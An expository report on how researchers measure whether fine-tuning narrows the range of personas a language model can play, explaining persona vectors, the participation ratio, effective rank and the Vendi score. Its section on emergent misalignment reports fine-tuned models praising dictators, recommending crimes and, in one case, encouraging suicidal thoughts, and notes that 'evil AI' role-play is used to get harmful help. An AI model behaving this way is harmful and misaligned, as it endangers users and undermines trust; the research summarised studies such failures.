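# Measuring loss of behavioural diversity after fine-tuning language models

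## Why fine-tuning might narrow the range of personas

A large language model can write as many different characters. If a prompt asks for a jester, a tour guide or a judge, the answers differ in content as well as tone. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, may narrow that range of characters, or it may change the characters without narrowing the range. Researchers test for this by having a model play many characters before and after fine-tuning, then comparing how much, and in how many ways, the characters differ.

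### Where the characters come from

A language model is first pretrained to predict how a text continues. The texts include books, news articles, code and forum conversations. Their writers differ in knowledge, goals and style, so predicting the texts well requires some representation of who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too. To continue the story plausibly, for instance by having David give her a lukewarm reference, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and remember that Linda doesn't know David wants the job. A character that a model represents in this way is called a persona, or role. In the tests that follow, a persona is a character that a prompt asks the model to play.

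A language model that has only been pretrained has no default character. The text so far determines which character it writes as. Post-training makes one character, the "Assistant", the default. Developers set up dialogues between a user and the Assistant and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and less harmful. The model then answers as the Assistant unless something in the conversation leads it to write as another character.

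Fine-tuned models can still play characters other than the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three openly available models with 275 roles and found that the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the Assistant, with evaluators and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. One of the three, Gemma 2 27B, also has a public pretrained version, and the main directions of difference were nearly identical in both versions. This is decent evidence that the personas date from pretraining, but it would be stronger if the pretrained model had played the roles itself instead of only processing responses written by the post-trained model.

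Further fine-tuning usually starts from a model that has already been trained as an assistant, which this report calls the original model. (Some papers call it the "base" model, a term others reserve for the pretrained model.) The model uses the same weights for every persona, so training only on the Assistant's replies can still change how it plays a tour guide.

### From a prompt to a vector

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) prompted Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, with 1,000 personas, telling it each time that it was role-playing as that persona. One was "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". The model splits such a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers. The lists then pass through 94 successive processing steps, called layers. Each layer computes something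 from the lists and adds the result to them. The running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. Different prompts produce different activations from the same weights.

Costa and Vicente recorded the residual stream after every layer at the last token of the prompt, where the list can reflect everything that came before and the reply is about to begin. This gives the tour guide 94 lists, and the list at each layer is its persona vector there. How the vectors compare matters more than the individual numbers, which mean little on their own. Each layer has 1,000 vectors, one for every member of the persona set, and the tour guide's is close to some of them and far from others. Costa and Vicente then repeated the recording with the same prompts in fine-tuned versions of the model.

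A persona vector can consist of questionnaire ratings instead of activations. The same tour guide also rated 30 statements from a morality questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5, including one about whether children need to learn respect for authority. The average ratings form a much shorter vector than the activations do.

### Emergent misalignment and two explanations of it

Fine-tuning might erode a model's personas, or it might only select a different one. Researchers have compared these possibilities in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task produces harmful behaviour far outside that task. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, they fine-tuned an assistant on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes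 in answer to questions unrelated to programming. Misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

Later studies often add a benign control, the same model fine-tuned by the same recipe on harmless data. Costa and Vicente used secure code as the harmless data. Without such a control, researchers could not separate the effect of the harmful content from the degradation that fine-tuning ordinarily causes.

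Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment with the persona selection model, in which pretraining leaves a model with a probability distribution over personas, including competing hypotheses about the Assistant's character. Each training example then serves as evidence, adding weight to the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's reply and reducing the weight of the others. Insecure code that nobody asked for is more likely to come from a malicious, subversive or sarcastic assistant than from a competent, ethical one, and such a character would misbehave in other situations too. The same reasoning explains why training on insecure code doesn't make the model broadly misaligned when the user's prompt explicitly requests that code, since the Assistant is then following instructions.

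On this view, fine-tuning changes which persona responds but leaves the set of available personas unchanged. Marks and colleagues say that post-training mainly affects the selection of personas and does not fundamentally restructure the model's concepts, but they do not quite commit to the set staying the same. Costa and Vicente make the stronger claim that the repertoire is preserved, and call this assistant-persona reweighting.

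A fair amount of evidence supports selection. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features. They found a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They also found that training on 200 benign examples was enough to undo the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. Such a quick recovery is easier to explain if the model still had the old Assistant persona, although Wang and colleagues measured misalignment, not how many personas the model could play. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026)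 saw a similar pattern in four openly available models, where features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation grew stronger and features for the assistant's identity grew weaker.

Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf isolated a few directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, and adding them to the model without this fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have been less targeted than the drop to zero suggests. These results all come from one model.

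Fine-tuning on harmful data does not always produce a consistently misaligned persona. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six harmful datasets. After training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, it chose a description of a misaligned AI as its own in at least 96% of trials. After training on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, it chose the description of an aligned AI every time, but still gave many harmful answers. These results are compatible with the account by Marks and colleagues, who never claimed that the Assistant is a single coherent persona, but the account becomes harder to test as it accommodates more patterns.

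Costa and Vicente think that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages a language model's "persona model", the internal machinery it uses to represent characters, tell them apart and keep each one consistent. They call this damage persona-model collapse. They suggest that when training shows the assistant role producing harmful content, the representations of "assistant", "helpful" and various misaligned notions become conflated, and the model loses distinctions it needs for every character. They report that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more extreme and less repeatable answers in character, and that in Qwen3-235B the persona vectors varied along fewer effective directions, mostly in the final layers.

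Persona vectors can help distinguish conflation from one kind of selection. If fine-tuning added the same "dark" shift to every persona vector, the tour guide and the judge would both be darker, but the difference between them would stay the same, and so would a count of directions such as the participation ratio. Conflation could change that count. But Costa and Vicente concede that a change of character need not be uniform. If the darker Assistant pulls some personas along more than others, the differences between them change even though the machinery that produces personas is intact. A lower count therefore rules out a uniform shift as the explanation, but not less uniform kinds of selection.

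Costa and Vicente say that both hypotheses can be true of the same model. A model might favour a darker Assistant and also be worse at keeping its characters apart. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists other explanations, based on the intent that the training data implies and on properties of the training process, and treats the question as open.

### Three ways to be less diverse

"Less diverse" can mean that personas differ in fewer ways, that they differ by smaller amounts, or that the model no longer adopts some of them when asked. The table illustrates the distinction with invented scores out of 10 for four personas, with warmth listed first and formality second.

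| Persona | Original model | Fewer kinds of difference | Smaller differences | Some personas not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tour guide | 8, 8 | 9, 9 | 6, 6 | 8, 8 |
| Jester | 8, 2 | 6, 6 | 6, 4 | 7, 7 |
| Judge | 2, 8 | 4, 4 | 4, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Hermit | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 7, 7 |

When personas differ in fewer ways, warmth and formality rise and fall together, so either score predicts the other, even though the four personas are spread out about as widely as before. This matters to anyone who uses a model to simulate a population. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models given profiles with 26 attributes kept the most stereotypically salient ones and dropped the rest. Voters simulated this way could disagree strongly, but only about one thing. The narrowing could, in principle, also make safety audits less effective. Marks and colleagues hope that auditors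 can look inside a model for traits such as deception, because fine-tuned models reuse representations from pretraining. If those representations merged, auditors would have fewer distinct traits to find.

Differences between personas can also shrink without becoming fewer in kind. In that column, warmth and formality still vary independently, but every gap is a third of its former size. Xiao and colleagues show that the most conservative and most liberal personas of one model give the same middle rating on a socially sensitive question. A pollster relying on such answers would underestimate disagreement, and a developer testing a product on simulated users would probably miss the unusual user who breaks it. Differences can even grow while the number of kinds falls. In one study, Costa and Vicente found personas' average questionnaire answers further apart after harmful fine-tuning, but fewer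 directions in the activations.

In the last column the model ignores the request for a jester or a hermit and replies as the Assistant. Lu and colleagues allowed for this by sorting responses into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still identifies as an AI but shows some of the role) and none. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports a milder form, in which safety training weakens a model's portrayal of villains, who need deceit, selfishness or cruelty to be believable. This matters to novelists and game designers. Unplayed roles can also affect a count of dimensions. Formality in that column now runs only from 7 to 8, so two unplayed roles have removed nearly all the variation in it, although the model may be as able as ever to portray an informal character. Someone would have to read the responses to tell whether the model had lost that ability or had just not played the roles.

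Some of this narrowing is deliberate. People often get harmful help from a model by asking it to play an "evil AI" or a criminal hacker, and developers would want to remove those personas. Models can also drift out of the Assistant role without being asked to. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant, and they recommend work on tying them more firmly. Their own method, activation capping, keeps activations within a normal range along the direction that separates the Assistant from other roles. Anthropic, where several of them work, reports that the method cut harmful responses by roughly half without hurting performance on capability benchmarks. A diversity test on a capped model would presumably detect a loss that the designers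 wanted.

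## The participation ratio and other counts of dimensions

Costa and Vicente reported that personas in Qwen3-235B vary along fewer effective directions. Such a claim depends on a rule for counting directions. The participation ratio (PR) is a count in which directions with little variation add little. Counting every direction with any variation would not work, because 1,000 persona vectors of 4,096 numbers each will nearly always differ at least slightly along 999 directions.

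### From persona vectors to eigenvalues

The calculation starts from a table with one row for each of the N personas and one column for each of the d numbers in a persona vector. Subtracting each column's mean gives a table X of differences from the average persona. Some researchers subtract a different mean or none, which changes the result. The covariance matrix, C = XᵀX / N, is a d × d table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each column, and its other entries show how much each pair of columns varies together.

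Correlated columns partly repeat each other, so counting columns would count the same difference more than once. The eigenvectors of C avoid this because they are perpendicular directions along which the personas vary without correlation. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the variance along it. The first eigenvector is the direction along which the personas vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. The list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum, and its sum is the total variance.

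The eigenvalues for the four invented personas from the previous section can be calculated by hand. In the original model, the tour guide, jester, judge and hermit score (8, 8), (8, 2), (2, 8) and (2, 2) for warmth and formality. The mean is (5, 5), and every persona lies 3 points above or below it on each scale. Each scale therefore has a variance of 9, and the two scales are uncorrelated, so the eigenvalues are 9 and 9. In the model with fewer kinds of difference, the scores are (9, 9), (6, 6), (4, 4) and (1, 1). All the variation lies along one diagonal line, and the eigenvalues are 17 and 0.

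### The participation ratio

With the eigenvalues written as λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the definition is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Eigenvalues of 9 and 9 give a PR of 18² / 162 = 2, and eigenvalues of 17 and 0 give a PR of 1. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is k. If the k nonzero eigenvalues are unequal, PR is less than k and usually not a whole number. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) compares PR with the rank of a matrix, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. Adding a tiny eigenvalue to k equal ones raises the rank to k + 1 but barely changes PR.

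PR is at least 1, its value when all the variation lies along a single direction, and at most the number of nonzero eigenvalues. That number cannot exceed d or, for centred vectors, N − 1, because the rows of X sum to zero and the last row therefore follows from the others. Two personas, for example, can differ only along a line. Under these limits, Costa and Vicente's 1,000 personas could in principle reach a PR of 999 in the activations but only 30 in the answers to a 30-item questionnaire. PR can reach N − 1 only if every persona is equally far from every other.

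Researchers can get the same number from comparisons between personas, without the covariance matrix. Let G = XXᵀ. This is an N × N table, and its entry for two personas is the inner product of their centred vectors, which means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. If v is an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue μ, then Xv is an eigenvector of XXᵀ with the same eigenvalue, because XXᵀ(Xv) = X(XᵀXv) = μXv. The nonzero eigenvalues of G are therefore N times those of C, and the factor N cancels in the ratio. The eigenvalues of G also add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal, and their squares add up to the sum of all its squared entries. Hence

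PR = (trace of G)² / (sum of the squared entries of G)

In the original toy model, each centred vector has an inner product of 18 with itself, −18 with its opposite (the tour guide with the hermit, the jester with the judge) and 0 with the other two. The matrix of these inner products has a trace of 72 and eight nonzero entries, each with a square of 324, so the participation ratio, 72² / (8 × 324), is again 2.

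For Qwen3-235B, this form needs a 1,000 × 1,000 table instead of a 4,096 × 4,096 one. It also makes it clearer that, if all the centred vectors have the same length, PR is 1 divided by the average squared cosine between personas, including each persona's comparison with itself. Because the cosine is squared, opposite vectors count as alike. If the hermit's vector is the exact reverse of the tour guide's, it adds no new direction.

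Ecologists use the same formula to count species. Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives a share p, and PR is then 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …). In a wood with ten oaks, one birch, one holly and one rowan, the squares of the species' shares add up to 103/169, or 0.61. This sum, known as Simpson's index, is the chance that two trees picked at random (putting the first back) belong to the same species. The inverse Simpson index is 1 divided by that sum, or 1.64, which is far below the four species present.

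The inverse Simpson index is one of the Hill numbers. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, describe these as the effective number of species under different weightings of rare and common ones. The order q sets the weighting in the formula (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1−q)). Order 0 counts every species equally, and order 2 gives the inverse Simpson index. As q approaches 1, the formula approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy, and as q approaches infinity, only the most common species affects the result. The result never rises as q increases.

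### One spectrum, several counts

Now suppose a persona set has eigenvalues 10, 1, 1 and 1, so the personas differ mostly along one direction and less along three others. The common ways of counting dimensions give quite different results.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank (order 0) | Number of nonzero eigenvalues | 4 |
| Effective rank (order 1) | Exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalue shares | 2.21 |
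| Participation ratio (order 2) | 13² / 103 | 1.64 |
| Largest eigenvalue only (infinite order) | 13 / 10 | 1.30 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 out of 13 | 3 |
| PR formula on singular values | (√10 + 3)² / 13 | 2.92 |
| Entropy formula on singular values | Exponential of the entropy of the singular-value shares | 3.41 |

For the effective rank, the shares are 10/13 and three times 1/13. The entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the shares, which is 0.794, and its exponential is 2.21. The component count adds eigenvalues from the largest down until they reach a chosen fraction of the total. Two components reach 85% and three reach 92%, so the count is two for a threshold of 80%, three for 90% and four for 95%. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, says such thresholds are often arbitrary. A whole-number count also stays the same through gradual changes and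 then jumps, which makes it awkward for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

The counts can differ just as widely on real data. Del Giudice analysed 617,180 Americans' answers to a personality questionnaire covering 30 narrow traits. He found an effective rank of 17.47, a PR of 10.78, and a value of 4.44 for the count that uses only the largest eigenvalue. None of these is the true number of personality dimensions. He recommends effective rank for general use and PR as a more conservative estimate, and considers the third count too insensitive for most purposes.

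PR gives little weight to small directions, so it can miss the loss of rarer personas. Suppose a spectrum has one eigenvalue of 100 and ten of 1, and the ten small directions separate the rarer personas. If fine-tuning erased all ten, the rank would fall from 11 to 1 and the effective rank from 1.67 to 1, but PR would fall only from 1.21 to 1, which a researcher could easily miss in a noisy measurement. Effective rank is better for detecting such losses, although it also responds more to small directions that are only noise.

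PR does not describe the shape of the spectrum either. A persona set whose only two directions have eigenvalues of 2.76 and 1 has the same PR, 1.64, as the set with four directions. Their effective ranks are 1.78 and 2.21 respectively, so reporting both counts is more informative than reporting one, and printing the spectrum is better still. As a rough guide, Chun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a PR of k typically meant that the k largest eigenvalues explained 70–80% of the variance.

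### Naming the spectrum

The last two rows of the table come from the difference between eigenvalues and singular values, which is easy to overlook. Many programs factor X directly and return its singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Up to a constant that cancels, the spectrum 10, 1, 1, 1 then becomes 3.16, 1, 1, 1. These values are more equal, so a researcher who forgets to square them gets a PR of 2.92 instead of 1.64. Roy and Vetterli originally defined effective rank in *The Effective Rank* (2007) from the shares of the singular values, whereas Del Giudice applies the same entropy formula to eigenvalues.

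*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how much a reader needs to know to interpret these counts. The researchers studied eight "reasoning personas", including a planner, an explorer and a verifier, in four openly available models. They prompted each model to show a persona's trait and then to suppress it, and took the difference between the average activations as the persona vector. They report that the "effective rank" of these vectors, which could be at most 8, was 3.74 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 2.83 for a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, 2.68 for Phi-4-reasoning and 1.85 for a small Nemotron model. They conclude that the personas partly overlap.

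In the main text, Herrmann and colleagues define this effective rank as the participation ratio of the "singular-value spectrum". The formula in their appendix is the ordinary PR, which squares every singular value first, although the name suggests the entropy formula and the main-text definition suggests unsquared singular values. Someone who applied that definition literally to another model would get higher figures than the appendix formula gives for the same vectors, and might wrongly conclude that the model had more varied personas. Herrmann and colleagues also don't mention subtracting the mean vector, which would remove any component that the eight vectors share equally. As they note, they built all eight from the same prompt template, which can lower the count on its own.

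The differences between the four models are harder to interpret. For steering, Herrmann and colleagues chose a different layer in each model, from layer 0 in Qwen2.5 to layer 31 in Nemotron. If the reported ranks were computed from persona vectors at those layers, part of the gap between 3.74 and 1.85 may be due to the choice of layer rather than the model.

Some papers deliberately use both spectra. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, apply PR to the covariance eigenvalues of a network's activations, but for one weight matrix they use the unsquared singular values because the algebra is simpler. The names of other measures can also be ambiguous. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, surveyed 21 diversity measures and found that "remote-clique" meant the sum of the distances between items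 in one paper and their mean in another. Following Del Giudice's advice to state where the eigenvalues came from seems the least a paper should do, and giving the formula is safer than relying on the measure's name.

### The Vendi score

Researchers often measure the diversity of texts or images with the Vendi score, which starts from a similarity function but leads to the same family of counts. In Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022), this function gives 1 when it compares an item with itself. For N items, it produces an N × N matrix K with ones along the diagonal. The eigenvalues of K/N add up to 1, so they behave like shares, and the Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy. The score ranges from 1 for identical items to N for completely dissimilar items.

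Pasarkar and Dieng extended the Vendi score to every order of the Hill numbers. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) gives a formula for order 2 that amounts to N² divided by the sum of the squared entries of K. Since the diagonal entries are all 1, N is the trace of K, and the formula is the pairwise form of PR with K in place of G. If the similarity function is the cosine between persona vectors, the order-2 Vendi score is the PR of those vectors after scaling each to length 1, with no mean subtracted, and the standard Vendi score is their effective rank.

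This match with activation space does not hold for other similarity functions, such as a Gaussian, which makes similarity fall sharply with distance. *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) explains that K/N still has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a kernel covariance matrix. But that matrix describes features implied by the similarity function, which need not correspond to directions in the activations. Two Vendi scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same similarity function with the same settings.

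Leaving the mean in can change the result substantially. Suppose four persona vectors have the same length and every pair has a cosine of 0.9, as might happen if they share a large component unrelated to persona. The eigenvalues of K are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The order-2 Vendi score is 1.17 and the standard one is 1.42, so the model appears to have little more than one character. After centring, three equal eigenvalues remain and PR is 3, the maximum for four personas. The results differ because the Vendi score measures how alike the personas are overall, while the centred PR describes only the ways in which they differ.

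### Local dimension

Some studies report a different quantity, the "intrinsic dimension", which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface or curve where the data lie. If a model represented tour guides of every age along a curve that bent through ten dimensions, age alone would be enough to locate any of them, so the intrinsic dimension would be 1. PR could be much higher, because the curve as a whole extends in many directions.

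TwoNN, a popular estimator of intrinsic dimension, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is often much further away than the first on a line, but the two tend to be at similar distances in a space of many dimensions, because most of a ball's volume there lies near its outer edge. If points are spread evenly at the scale of these distances, the natural logarithm of the second distance divided by the first averages 1 divided by the dimension. TwoNN therefore estimates the dimension as 1 divided by the observed average.

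Intrinsic dimension can be higher or lower than the PR. A dense cloud of points with variances 10, 1, 1 and 1 has an intrinsic dimension of 4, because a point can move in four independent directions within it, but its PR is 1.64. Del Giudice warns against treating one as an approximation of the other. A study that finds a lower TwoNN estimate after fine-tuning does not contradict one that finds a higher PR.

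Local estimators such as TwoNN depend less on the number of samples, whereas Chun and colleagues show that a PR computed from few samples is heavily biased. But the same paper points out that TwoNN is often highly sensitive to noise and cannot measure the overall dimension. TwoNN also relies on each persona having close neighbours, and a few hundred deliberately varied characters may be too far apart for the estimate to be local.

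### Changes that PR misses or misrepresents

PR depends only on each eigenvalue's share of the total. If every persona moves halfway to the mean, each difference halves and each variance falls to a quarter. The spectrum 10, 1, 1, 1 becomes 2.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, and the total variance falls from 13 to 3.25, but PR is still 1.64. Fine-tuning could therefore shrink all the differences between personas by the same factor, until users could barely tell them apart, without changing PR.

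Rotating all the vectors together also leaves PR unchanged, and Roy and Vetterli prove both properties for effective rank. The count could therefore stay the same after fine-tuning even if the model's characters now differ along entirely new directions, for example in menace and deceit instead of warmth and formality. It also stays the same if two personas exchange vectors, so that the model plays the jester when asked for the judge. These properties are useful when a researcher only wants to count directions, but they make an unchanged PR weak evidence of an unchanged repertoire.

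PR can also rise when personas become less distinct. Suppose the largest eigenvalue falls from 10 to 4 while the other three stay at 1. Total variance drops from 13 to 7 and no new direction appears, but PR rises from 1.64 to 2.58 and effective rank from 2.21 to 3.17, because the remaining variation is more evenly divided. This could plausibly happen in a language model. Lu and colleagues found that roles differ most in how closely they resemble the Assistant, and fine-tuning that pulled unusual characters part of the way towards the Assistant would shrink that difference. A paper that reported only PR might then describe the loss as a gain in diversity.

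PR can also fall when the personas move further apart. For example, doubling the largest eigenvalue to 20 preserves every old distinction but lowers PR to 1.31. The threshold is the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by the sum of the eigenvalues, which is 103/13, or about 7.9, for the original spectrum. A small increase in variance lowers PR if it is along a direction whose eigenvalue exceeds this threshold, and raises PR along any other direction. A fall in PR after fine-tuning may therefore mean that the small differences shrank or that a large one grew, and the eigenvalues themselves are needed to tell which.

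### Companion measures

Total variance is a natural measure to use alongside PR. It is the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the average squared distance of the personas from their mean. For the toy models of the previous section, using both measures distinguishes changes that we could confuse if we used only one.

| Toy model | Total variance | Mean pairwise distance | PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 6.83 | 2.00 |
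| Fewer kinds of difference | 17 | 6.13 | 1.00 |
| Smaller differences | 2 | 2.28 | 2.00 |
| Some personas not adopted | 5.75 | 3.17 | 1.07 |

Total variance barely changes when one kind of difference is lost, and PR does not reflect the smaller differences at all. The measures can also give opposite results in real data. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that language models' metaphors about time were closer together than those about most other topics, but varied in more directions than those about nearly all other topics. A weakness of total variance is that it depends on the scale of the activations. If fine-tuning makes every activation 10% larger, total variance rises by 21% even though the personas are no more different relative to the size of the vectors.

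Mean pairwise distance is easier to explain, but it adds little information beyond total variance. For N personas, the mean squared distance between two different personas is the total variance multiplied by 2N/(N − 1), so the two measures carry the same information when the persona set is fixed. The ordinary mean distance differs slightly because extreme personas influence it less. Doubling every difference doubles the mean distance and quadruples total variance, so the fair comparison is between total variance and the square of the mean distance. If total variance rises by a much larger factor than that square, the distances have become more uneven, perhaps because a few personas have moved far from the rest. Herrmann and colleagues define distance as 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine, which gives opposite vectors a distance of zero. This definition suits a search for separate axes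 but not a measurement of how far apart two characters are.

A benchmark by Su and colleagues also provides direct evidence against using mean distance as the only measure of diversity. They built sets of 10,000 items, varying the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them or how far apart the categories lay, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, mean pairwise distance agreed with the correct ranking only about half as well as it had on simulated data. A measure based on the order-2 Vendi score did consistently better on both. These results should be read with caution because the sentences had topics, not personas, and the result for mean distance improved with a different text-embedding model. Still, the benchmark supports using a measure based on the spectrum alongside one based on distance.

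Neither kind of measure shows whether the personas still differ in the same ways. Researchers can check this by comparing the two models' subspaces. They take the m leading eigenvectors of each model and make them the columns of two matrices, U for the original model and V for the fine-tuned one. The overlap is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV, divided by m. It is 1 if both models use the same m-dimensional subspace and 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular. Two random subspaces have an average overlap of m/d, which is about 0.002 for m = 10 and d = 4,096. The comparison makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned copy, because they share a set of coordinates, but not for two unrelated models.

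Ratzon and Barak use a simpler alignment score, the cosine of the smallest angle between the two subspaces. This score can overstate the alignment. If two three-dimensional subspaces share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their score is 1, the maximum, while the overlap defined above is 1/3.

Overlap can be unreliable when eigenvalues are nearly equal. With the spectrum 10, 1, 1, 1 and m = 2, any of the three minor directions could come second, so the overlap might be low even if only the noise has changed. Researchers can choose m at a clear gap in the spectrum, which here means m = 1 or m = 4. They can also compute the share of the fine-tuned model's total variance that lies inside the original model's subspace, which gives large differences more weight than small ones.

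## Turning personas into vectors

Researchers compute the participation ratio from a set of persona vectors, so its value depends on how they obtain those vectors. One method averages a model's activations over answers given in character. Another records the activations once, at the end of the prompt that describes the character. Fine-tuning could affect only one of these measurements, because it may change how a model answers in character without changing how it processes the description.

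### Averaging over answers

Lu and colleagues used the averaging method to map the personas of three models. They drew up 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, with help from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote five system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation) for each role. Under every prompt, each model answered the same 240 questions, which were meant to draw different answers from different characters, such as what the speaker thinks of people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 responses per role, or 330,000 per model.

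A model sometimes declines a role or only partly plays it, so Lu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini score every response from 0 to 3. A refusal scored 0, an offer to help without taking on the role scored 1, partial role-play scored 2, and full role-play scored 3. They kept a role if at least ten of its responses were full role-play or at least ten were partial role-play. They treated the two categories separately, so one role could yield two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".

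To turn the surviving responses into a vector, they recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for every response token and took the mean. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reuses this recipe and writes it as an average within each response, followed by an average across responses:

persona vector = (1/R) Σᵣ (1/Tᵣ) Σₜ hᵣₜ

Here R is the number of responses, Tᵣ is the number of tokens in response r, and hᵣₜ is the list of activations at token t. Averaging within each response first gives every response equal weight, whereas a single mean over all tokens would give more weight to questions the character answers at length.

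These vectors reflect how the model behaves as each persona, because the activations come from words it wrote in character. They also contain sampling noise. The model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so a second run would give different responses and slightly different vectors.

### How many directions Lu and colleagues found

A few directions accounted for most of the differences between roles. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as calm and flippant, instead of roles.

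| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of variance, roles | Components for 70% of variance, traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

The first component, which runs from assistant-like roles to fantastical ones, is the most reliable of these results. The order of the roles along it was nearly the same in every model, with pairwise correlations above 0.92. The Assistant lay 3% of the way from one end of the roles' range. Agreement was much weaker by the third component, where the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.56 and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to either.

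The recipe may have enlarged the first component. There are more vectors than roles, so at least 102 roles in Llama, 173 in Gemma and 188 in Qwen must have both a full and a partial version. The two versions of a role differ in whether the model still presents itself as an AI, which is presumably close to what the first component measures.

It is unclear why Llama needs 19 components and Gemma only 4. Llama had the fewest vectors, so a larger sample can't be the reason. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls the evidence that persona vectors form a structured space promising but limited, because it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models. That caution seems right for the exact counts, but the agreement on the first component is harder to dismiss.

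### Recording the end of the prompt

In the other method, researchers record the activations at the last token of the persona prompt, as Costa and Vicente did, without generating any answers. The same prompt gives the same vector every time, apart from rounding, so there is no sampling noise. The method also takes little compute, since 1,000 personas require 1,000 short computations instead of hundreds of thousands of written answers.

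The vector mainly captures how the model interprets the description. A model might represent a ruthless villain in detail but then write him as merely grumpy, and the vector might not reflect the difference. It probably does contain some information about the coming answer, though. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that post-trained models, unlike pretrained models, largely settle on a topic for an open-ended reply before writing its first token.

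If each vector is taken from a single token and the prompt ends with the persona's description, the tour guide's vector comes from the word "flora" and another persona's from a different word. Part of the difference between the two vectors may then be due to those words. Chat models usually add formatting tokens after the user's text, so every persona's vector can be taken from the same token. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compared four such tokens across 512 concepts and found that the choice of token could greatly affect how well the resulting vectors steered a model.

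Activations averaged over a model's answer seem to retain more of what a prompt describes than activations from the prompt itself. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave 1,024 image captions to Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine each scene. They then measured how well similarities between the model's activations matched similarities between the images. The match was 0.410 for generated tokens and 0.184 for prompt tokens. Averaging over the generated tokens also gave a better match than using any single one of them, while averaging over the prompt brought no such gain. The study tested scenes rather than characters, so it is only indirect evidence about personas.

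Even vectors taken from answers may be only loosely related to behaviour. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded the activations at the last token of each answer, averaged them over 40 questions and subtracted the activations that the model produced without a persona. They tested the vectors on trios of personas. In each trio, one persona's answers to a separate set of situational questions closely resembled the reference persona's, while the other's were very different. The ordinary distance between vectors identified the more similar persona in 61–62% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A distance that followed the curved shape of the data reached 66–68%. These results are weak for trios chosen to be clear-cut, although the last token of an answer may be a poor place to measure. Either way, counting directions in the activations does not measure how many ways characters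 differ in behaviour.

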